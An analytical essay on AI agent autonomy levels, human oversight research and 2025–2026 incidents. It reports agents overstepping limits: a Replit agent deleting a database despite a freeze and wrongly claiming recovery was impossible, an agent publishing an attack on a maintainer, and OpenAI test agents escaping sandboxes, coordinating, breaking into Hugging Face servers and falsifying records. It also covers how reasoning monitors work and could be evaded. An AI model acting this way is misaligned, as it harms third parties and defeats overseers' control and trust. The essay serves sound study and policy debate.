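Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund because her $40 kettle arrived broken. The table shows how her request would be handled at each of the five levels in Mitchell and colleagues' paper.

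| Level | What the software does | Decision that passes from person to system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Summarises her email for a clerk | None |
| 2. Router | Sorts the email as a refund request, after which a fixed program applies the shop's rules | Which path the request takes |
| 3. Tool call | Calls the shop's refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount | Which order to refund, and how much to pay |
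| 4. Multi-step agent | Looks up the order, asks for a photograph, pays her, complains to the courier and closes the case | What to do next, and when to stop |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs a new program when none of the shop's tools will do | Which actions are possible at all |

As early as level 2, the shop's rules might automatically refund anything under $50, so the customer could get her money without the clerk or anyone else at the shop reading her email. At level 4, nobody can list every sequence of steps the agent might take, but the programmers can still list every tool it has, because they wrote those tools.

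That stops being true at level 5. Suppose the customer paid for half of the kettle with a gift card, which the refund tool can't handle. The agent might write a short program that changes the balance on her card directly in the shop's database. This may be what the shop would have wanted. But if the program has a mistake, it could change the balance on every card, and there may be no safeguard against that because nobody expected the refund agent to touch the database.

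### How small errors add up

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance that it gets all n steps right is

rⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its chance of having made no mistakes falls below one half at the 69th step. To complete 100 steps without a mistake nine times out of ten, it would have to average no more than about one mistake in 950 steps.

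This is an illustration, and real agents can do better or worse. Their errors often share a cause. Suppose one customer in a hundred gives the wrong order number, and the agent then gets every step of that customer's case wrong but handles every other case perfectly. It is still 99 per cent reliable per step, but it now completes 99 per cent of cases without a mistake.

Agents can also notice their own errors. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and it completes about 90 per cent of the 100-step tasks. METR found that recent models can often finish tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which suggests that they make far fewer than one mistake in a hundred steps or repair most of their mistakes. But some errors are hard to repair. For example, an agent that mistakenly sends money to a stranger can't make him return it.

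The formula also leaves out how much harm an error does. If a person checks every tenth step, a wrong order number might take the shop a few minutes to fix. Without those checks, the agent could refund the wrong customer, cancel her next order and report her for fraud, all because of the same mistake. The potential for such harm is a better reason to worry about long chains of unsupervised steps than the 37 per cent figure.

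### Who is responsible for an agent

Mitchell and colleagues built on earlier work that tried to say what makes software more or less of an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that matter, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without telling it how to reach it.
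- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if designed to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine scores low on these characteristics because somebody writing a literature review still has to type the queries, choose the papers and take the notes. A system that takes only the topic and returns the finished review scores much higher. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but do only what their designers intended. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but say they lack agency.

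Critics of the 2023 pause letter had complained that talk of powerful digital minds hides the companies behind them. Chan and colleagues accept most of that complaint but deliberately use the word "agency" to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who insist software cannot be an agent will fail to notice when they are handing decisions over to it.

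Like the letter's critics, they say that people remain responsible for what agents do, and they compare this to an employer's liability for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison doesn't settle how a shop that lets an agent pay refunds should share the blame with the company that made the model. But a shop that knows it can't predict what an agent will do has more reason to be careful about what it lets the agent access.

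Some of the harms they expect would be hard to trace to any single decision. They mention evidence that one rent-setting program may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each of the program's recommendations looks unremarkable, so a person approving them one by one might never notice a problem.

### The private data that agents need

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objected to the access agents need to people's personal data when she spoke at the South by Southwest conference in Texas in March 2025. She compared using an agent to putting one's brain in a jar. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. To do this, it would need access to the user's web browser, credit card, calendar and messaging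 app. It would probably also send much of this data to a company's servers, since the most capable models are too big to run on a phone.

Encryption doesn't solve this. Signal scrambles messages in transit, but they have to be readable on the phones at either end. An agent that can read the screen can read the messages, including what the user's friends wrote without agreeing to share it with an AI company.

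Whittaker's argument also applies to agents well below Mitchell's highest level of autonomy, because an agent with four fixed tools could arrange the whole evening. Asking for the user's approval before each purchase wouldn't help much, since the agent would already have read the calendar and messages. A careful developer could reduce the problem by giving the agent a card with a $100 limit, showing it only which evenings are free, and having the user send the messages. But each restriction makes the agent less convenient, and companies compete on convenience. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that people readily give up control of their data to save time.

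### Whether anyone wants unlimited autonomy

It is not entirely clear what Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit. They sometimes describe the highest level of autonomy simply as the ability to write and run new code. In December 2024, their employer, Hugging Face, had released smolagents, a free library for building agents, whose main type of agent writes its actions as code and runs them. Aymeric Roucher, who helped introduce the library, is among the people they thank for contributing to their paper. Presumably they did not want Hugging Face to withdraw the library. More likely, they oppose agents that can write and run code outside any limits people have set.

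But on that reading, Mitchell and colleagues have few opponents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares scales of autonomy, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One scale reserves the label for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Their own examples of the opposing side include a 1996 robotics study and Alex Garland, who directed the film *Ex Machina*. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a set of levels that does not include unlimited autonomy. At the second-highest level, an agent can act alone only within "a bounded authority envelope", and at the highest it can also pass some of that limited authority to other agents.

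According to *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), many researchers have an "autonomy-first" mindset, in which less human involvement is always better and complete independence is the ultimate goal. The paper calls deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world situations a significant risk "at this stage of development", which leaves open that they might be acceptable later. The title of *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes no such exception, though the paper cites Erich Riesen's moral case for autonomous weapons.

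Chan and colleagues explain why the pressure is likely to continue. A company saves money whenever an agent needs less help from people, and an army may fear that an enemy will react faster if its machines don't wait for orders. The shop in the refund example could therefore get close to full autonomy without deciding to. It might raise the limit for automatic refunds, then let the agent write small programs to save the programmers' time, then stop reading those programs because they nearly always work.

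Mitchell and colleagues' paper seems to have received few direct replies. On its Hugging Face discussion page, someone posted a chatbot's critique recommending regulated autonomy instead of prohibition. Another person replied that the critique was wrong but sounded plausible, so posting it proved the paper's point about misplaced trust. That was a good answer to the person who posted it, but regulated autonomy is a serious alternative and deserves a better defense.

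### Whether risk rises steadily with autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. It names five levels after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next, a *collaborator* shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent gets stuck or proposes a consequential action. At the highest level, an *observer* can only read a log of what the agent does and switch it off.

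This scale measures something different from Mitchell and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same tools each time, including one for running code. If the agent asks its user before running a program it has written, the user is an approver or has a more active role, but the agent's ability to write and run code could put it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. A refund agent with four fixed tools and no clerk would be at Feng and colleagues' highest level but only at Mitchell and colleagues' fourth.

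Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of the highest level of autonomy probably outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound when no user steps in. But they make two exceptions. One is when the material is so complex that a person who interfered would introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided. The other is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

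Driverless cars are a more familiar example. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that they must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult anyone. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 45 metres in the second and a half a passenger might take to react. If the car had to ask permission to brake, people would have more control, but more of them would die. This counts against the general claim that people face more risk whenever they give up more control, but not against Mitchell and colleagues' prohibition, because a car can brake without writing new code.

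Partial autonomy can even be the most dangerous arrangement. A driver pays attention to the road, and a passenger in a reliable robot taxi doesn't need to. But someone who has sat behind the wheel for months while the car drives itself may not be ready to take over in an emergency. Risk could therefore rise as a system takes over more of the work, then fall once it no longer needs a person to step in. Whether risk does fall depends on how good the system is, so the level of autonomy alone can't determine how dangerous a system is.

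### Levels and permissions

An agent's danger often depends more on what it can access than on how independently it works. A router that can launch missiles is much more dangerous than an agent that writes its own code inside a sealed simulation. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice.

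*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* separates autonomy from permission to act more formally, by defining autonomy independently of permission. A shop using a scheme like this could allow its agent to handle refunds of up to $500 but require a clerk's approval for those above $50. The $500 limit is a permission, and the approval requirement restricts how independently the agent can use it.

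Mitchell and colleagues reasonably answer that an agent able to write code might find a way around its permissions. They say it can be unclear whether an agent will create a process that overrides one of its guardrails. This is the best reason for drawing a line at the highest level, but its strength depends on where the guardrail is. If the $500 limit is in a file the agent can edit, the agent could change it, but rewriting its own software wouldn't get it past a limit that the shop's bank enforces. Even outside limits can have holes, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents showed, so a developer would be unwise to rely on only one.

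Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit evidence to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, and would have to apply again after adding a tool. The outside body could test the agent by having it first attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed, a person would give it gradually more help until it reached the required score. The amount of help it needed would determine its level.

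An agent might need a lot of help because its designers told it to consult people, or because it is bad at the job. Under this test, an incompetent agent could get a certificate for low autonomy even if nothing stopped it from acting alone and doing damage. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is separate from ability, so a certificate should also cover what happens when the agent could go ahead without its user.

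TrustX's risk framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues' scale is probably easier for a business to use, because a manager can see whether a clerk is approving refunds or just watching them. Mitchell and colleagues' scale shows whether the programmers can still list what the agent can do, which the manager might miss. A safety assessment needs both scales and a list of permissions.

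### Whether people can oversee agents

Both scales assume that keeping a person involved makes a difference. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of the programs governments use to make or inform decisions. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials must have discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found that the great majority of research suggests people can't do what these policies ask.

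People tend to accept a computer's answer even when there is evidence against it. Police in London judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When people do overrule a program, they often make things worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected a program's advice to release defendants, and so locked up more people. Explaining the program's reasoning doesn't reliably help, because an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Green mentions an exception, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their program's errors.

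Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a refund agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A clerk checks them all, catches half of the errors, and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the correct decisions. That leaves 50 of the agent's errors and adds 198 of the clerk's, for a total of 248, compared with 100 if nobody had checked. The review might still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are $5,000 payments to fraudsters and her own mistakes cost $40 each. But nobody can tell without measuring both kinds of error, and Green found that policies calling for oversight rarely refer to such evidence.

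He adds that oversight lets the people in charge avoid blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But the chief and the companies that sold the system had chosen to use it, and the chief himself estimated that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Much of Green's evidence is about single predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are harder to supervise. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and often its messages to other agents, which all arrive faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in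 which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed its code was correct if it passed the tests.

Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves her unprepared when she has to step in. A clerk who has approved an agent's refunds for a year may no longer remember how to investigate a suspicious one. Developers can make the problem worse if they treat quick approvals as a sign of success in training, because they may inadvertently teach the agent to write confident summaries that tired people approve without reading.

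Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Psychologists have studied complacency around automation for decades, but the evidence on lasting damage to people's skills from AI agents is newer, and some of it is programmers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call a much-quoted brain-scan study initial evidence, but it measured people writing essays with a chatbot's help, not overseeing an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, though they describe it as a potential one.

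They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is already under way. That difference is real and may mean people take longer to adapt, but it doesn't show that they can't.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose many remedies. A clerk might write down her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that it doesn't influence hers. She could review a finished case as a whole instead of approving every click, and handle some refunds without the agent to stay in practice. Her employer could also plant known errors among the refunds she checks. If she caught 12 of 20, it could estimate that she misses about two in every five real errors. The three researchers admit that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance,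 which a manager could misuse, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Experiments support some of these measures. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them a program's suggestion can improve the result. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but doesn't remove it. It is less clear how well these measures work for someone who supervises an agent for eight hours a day. Most employers buy agents to save labour, so they may be reluctant to spend much of the saving on better supervision.

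In the 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to keep some control over agents, but the 2026 paper gives many reasons to think that a person in the loop may have very little. The officers who caught the false alarm in 1980 could compare it with other warning systems, but someone who approves an agent's actions often sees only what the agent shows them. An agent at the third or fourth level may therefore be less safe than the scale implies if a person approves its actions without much thought. An agent with a strict spending limit may be safer than the scale implies, even if no one approves its actions.

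Green wants what he calls institutional oversight. He doesn't conclude that governments should let the programs run alone, or that they should never use them. Before an agency uses a program for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the program is suitable and provide evidence that any human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then have to review and approve the explanation before the agency could start. This would be excessive for a shop handling refunds, but it seems about right for a benefits office. Under such a rule, Michigan would have had to defend its fraud program in public before using it to accuse anyone.

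## 2025–2026: What agents in use have shown

Green's rule would require an agency to produce its evidence before it uses a program. Most of the evidence about AI agents has instead come from people who gave an agent access to something valuable and then found out what it would do.

### A deleted database and a hostile blog post

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds programs from plain-English descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The project was also in a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent deleted his live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more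 than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would be impossible. He tried anyway and got everything back, as the software blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature he needed.

This happened in ordinary use, though Lemkin was also testing the product. He had kept the right to approve changes, but the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because the agent could still delete things. A read-only database login would have protected the data whatever the agent did. The case fits Mitchell's complaint to the Institute for Security and Technology that security has not advanced along with agents. Lemkin had also had plenty of warning from invented data and unrequested changes, but Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive about the service at the end of the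 eighth day, the day before he discovered the deletion.

Other companies have had similar accidents. Futurism reports that at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to much of the internet, followed mistaken changes by Amazon's coding tool. At Meta, an agent only answered a question, but the answer was wrong and an engineer acted on it. A Meta spokesperson said the engineer should have known better or made other checks. An agent with very little autonomy can therefore contribute to an accident if someone trusts it.

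Scott Shambaugh, the victim in the next case, had not chosen to use an agent. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. By early 2026, coding agents were sending such projects a lot of poor code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which Shambaugh explains that matplotlib had begun to require that any new code have a human in the loop who could show they understood the changes.

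In February an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. Willison (2026) thought the agent was running on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up their own agent. The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later backtracked and apologized.

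The person who set up the agent eventually came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post preserved by Longterm Wiki, they wanted to see, as a social experiment, whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had put it on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data, and they switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it was doing. They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the article appeared. It is hard to know how much the agent did unprompted, since the only account of its instructions comes from this person, who has an obvious reason to play down their own part.

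Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, but it couldn't stop the agent from publishing an attack on Shambaugh's reputation elsewhere. The isolated computer protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, who for some time had nobody to complain to. In The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he warns about agents that separate actions from their consequences.

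### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused a much bigger incident in July 2026, during an internal test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them. Some may have no known solution.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it could write and run code. It had no internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. But it could install software from a store on OpenAI's network, and the store itself could reach the internet. The break-in then developed roughly as follows:

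1. In May, during training, agents began leaving files in the store that other agents could read. They also got the store to send requests to the internet for them.
2. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a later security problem did not know how much it mattered. In early July they rebuilt the store after an outage, which happened to wipe the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.
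3. By 8 July agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board.
4. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them on the board.
5. Over the next few days agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and collected more passwords.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

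Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers. But some had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into another company's servers mainly to learn about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

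No person approved the agents' individual steps. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to learn what the models could do. Its automatic monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, were not running on these tests. Its security staff did not notice the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected. The disclosed damage is small compared with what someone could do with the same access, but calling the incident a test is a little misleading, because Hugging Face's servers were real and the company had not agreed to take part.

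The records support several of the worries about oversight that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raised. The agents sent the 70,000 messages in about five days. At ten seconds per message, a person would have needed 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all, and the messages were only part of what an overseer would have had to follow. In about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record, though always on a small scale, by making one command look like another.

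One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A rule that an agent must wait for approval offers little protection if the agent can't tell who is entitled to give it.

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. Some agents declined, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

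Outsiders can know only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, saw more than a thousand full transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. But they looked mostly at one week in July, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. They did not investigate the company's response, so nearly everything known about what its staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI. The company has been fairly frank, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of missed warnings from OpenAI's own technical report.

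### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Mitchell and her three co-authors don't seem to have published a detailed response to the break-in, which is a little surprising given their ties to Hugging Face. The closest thing to one is *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Ranjit Singh and Samir Passi. Passi has also written with Mitchell and Ghosh about the problems of supervising agents.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it implies that the agents' autonomy caused the break-in and so obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. He and Passi prefer "delegated discretion", meaning the freedom a company gives an agent to choose a course of action. This is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' view that risk grows with autonomy, because somebody decides how much autonomy to give an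 agent, and in this case it was OpenAI.

Yoshua Bengio and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, disagreed along similar lines. Bengio called the break-in a "wake-up call" because it showed outside the laboratory that agents would cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* quotes Dignum's reply that blaming the agent's recklessness is a category error. She sees such behaviour as evidence about the developer's tests and safeguards. She thinks the wording matters because people who blame the agent will want research on making agents behave, while those who blame the company will want compulsory testing, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm.

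Lawyers may soon have to choose between these descriptions. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries that touch on the break-in. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect managers' decisions will end up building the company's defence for it.

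The facts mostly support the critics on responsibility. OpenAI set tasks that may have been impossible, turned off safeguards, ran no monitors and restarted the tests without understanding what its staff had seen in May. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Early reports also blamed OpenAI for isolating the test badly. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. That may excuse the first escape, but the agents had already escaped once by July.

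Still, a company just as careless with a weaker model would not have had this problem. To prevent the next break-in, engineers need to know what the agents did and what in their training encouraged it. OpenAI found, for example, that this kind of cheating had become more common during one training run, which then reinforced it. Describing all this need not excuse anyone.

In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about agent "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves, and for comparing one agent to Alexander the Great. She points out that there is no evidence the agents felt anything. But some accounts attribute too little to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying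 to break things". The August reports make it hard to maintain that the AI didn't know, since one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. One can treat such text as good evidence of what an agent will do next without settling whether the agent knows anything.

Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, describes the agents' behavior as obedience because they broke out to serve a goal that people had given them. He concludes that responsibility stays with whoever sets the goals. That conclusion seems right, but "obedience" is too simple. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, and they did neither. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering passwords and access for the group. Their behavior shows that the goal a person assigns can be a poor guide to what a large group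 of agents will do, though it doesn't show that the agents had goals of their own in any deep sense.

### Why test results are not accident rates

A list of incidents is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm. Newspapers report it when an agent deletes a database, but not the thousands of jobs that other agents do without incident the same day. On the other hand, companies have good reasons to keep their own accidents quiet.

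Controlled tests include the runs in which nothing happened, so they can be used to estimate how often incidents occur. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reportedly recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with safeguards off. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be from about 5 to 14 per cent.

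The British figure of one run in twelve does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Testers set up situations in which an agent could exceed its instructions, while ordinary tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet mostly give it no such opportunity. The safeguards were also off. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the British figure fell by a factor of 100, it would be about one run in 1,200. Nobody has shown that it would, because the two tests may measure different things. Even at that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about eight of them to include an unsanctioned action.

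A test could also underestimate the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved things together that none of them could have done alone, and a test that runs one agent at a time would miss this. People may also give an agent far more valuable access than a tester does. The British result is still good evidence that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions when nothing stops them. It can help developers compare models or safeguards, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many accidents to expect.

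To work that out, the hospital would need to know what its staff let agents do, and people tend to let them do more with practice. Figures Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, its programming agent, show that new users let it run without approving each action in roughly a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two-fifths. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which may well be a more sensible use of their time. But this works only for mistakes that someone can see and stop, and Lemkin could not have stopped the deletion because he didn't know about it.

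### What agents save

Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in complete autonomy. Less autonomous agents are plainly useful, and the best evidence comes from programming. Agents working under human supervision reportedly took 11 days to convert 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. A team would normally expect to spend many months on a job that size.

The job suited agents unusually well because the new program was meant to do what the old one did, and programmers could find many of the differences by running tests. It was also partly a showcase for Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had bought Bun in December 2025. Critics say they want this kind of work, a defined task with a way to check the result. The conversion shows that an agent can be very useful without unlimited autonomy, and it gives no reason to think the work would have gone better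 without the supervisors.

It is harder to say how much agents help with everyday programming. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence about present agents. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down, which is a reason to be careful with companies' reports of how much time their employees save.

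Whether the savings justify the risk depends heavily on how much an error costs to undo. Suppose an agent saves $60 of a programmer's time on each task but occasionally destroys a database, at a cost of $50,000. The agent is worth using only if this happens less than once in about 833 tasks. If a reliable backup cuts the cost of each deletion to $600, the agent could destroy the database once in eleven tasks and still save money. A backup can therefore improve safety more than a large improvement in the agent would.

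Adding up benefits and harms leaves out who bears the harms. Lemkin both benefited from Replit's agent and suffered the loss, so he could decide whether to keep using it. Shambaugh got no benefit from MJ Rathbun, and damage to a reputation can't be undone by restoring a backup. OpenAI learned what its models could do, while Hugging Face had to clean up its own servers. An agent's owner may reasonably accept a risk that strangers would refuse.

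### A ban, permissions or containment

The three main cases support some parts of the argument against fully autonomous agents much better than others. Mitchell and colleagues warned that steps which look harmless can add up to something harmful. OpenAI's account of how the message boards began is a clear example, since the first messages were often just notes an agent had left for itself. Mitchell and colleagues also worried that an agent able to write code might override its own guardrails, which was a reasonable guess in 2025 and has since happened on a large scale.

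The critics' broader claim, that risk rises steadily with autonomy, has weaker support. Nobody has compared similar agents doing similar work at different levels of autonomy. In the Meta case, an agent caused trouble without taking any action, and OpenAI's measurements suggest that a model's danger can depend heavily on the software and instructions around it.

The cases also differ in what would have prevented the harm.

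| Case | Ban on agents with no limits set by people | Tighter permissions | Better containment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Little effect, since Lemkin had set limits | Read-only access would have prevented the deletion | A stored copy let him recover the data |
| Matplotlib | Hard to enforce against an anonymous person with free software | A rule that a person approves each post might have prevented it | Isolation protected the operator but not Shambaugh |
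| Hugging Face | Unclear, since OpenAI had set limits and the agents got round them | No access to the shared software store would have closed the agents' way out | OpenAI says its monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in |

Restricting permissions is the best remedy in the first two cases. Removing an agent's ability to delete or publish has little downside and doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the agent understands. But the operator has to want to do it, and MJ Rathbun's operator had little reason to, because the harm fell on someone else. Liability might have helped more in that case, if anyone could have found out whom to sue.

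OpenAI's claim about its monitors needs some caution because the company made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. The monitors also rely on what a model writes as it reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning would probably have worked in July. A later model might learn to disguise its reasoning too, especially if its training rewarded reasoning that the monitors didn't flag.

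The Hugging Face case is the hardest one for people who would rather limit agents' permissions than ban fully autonomous agents. OpenAI had given its agents limited permissions, and they obtained more. If an agent can do that, whether it stays limited or becomes fully autonomous depends on how well the limits work, whatever its developer intended. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly say that OpenAI had unintentionally built something very close to what they wanted to prohibit.

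But it is difficult to turn this into a rule. A regulator who wanted to ban agents that can break out of their limits would have to find out which ones can, and the obvious test is to put them in a sandbox and see whether they escape. OpenAI was running a similar test when its agents got out. Containment therefore has to come first under either policy. If nobody can build a sandbox that reliably holds a particular model, that is a strong argument for not giving the model any tools, and it is better supported than the argument for a general rule about levels of autonomy.

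OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and now requires monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants software that automatically shuts down agents when something serious goes wrong. The software would act without human approval, but a mistaken shutdown would usually lose OpenAI only some work, and its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for several days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

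## 2025–2026: Calls to ban or slow development, and where the two camps agree

OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown assumes that people will still be able to switch off a system that goes wrong. Pause advocates expect people to lose that ability once AI is capable enough, so they want governments to prevent anyone from building AI that capable. In 2025 and 2026, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for this, and the heads of several large AI companies said they might want to slow down too. The critics reached some of the same conclusions through different arguments, though most of the best-known critics seem to have stayed out of the pause advocates' campaigns.

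### The argument for stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder). They point out that training makes a system's outputs score well without showing developers how the system produces them. They think that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will learn to pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps it succeed, and that its goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended.

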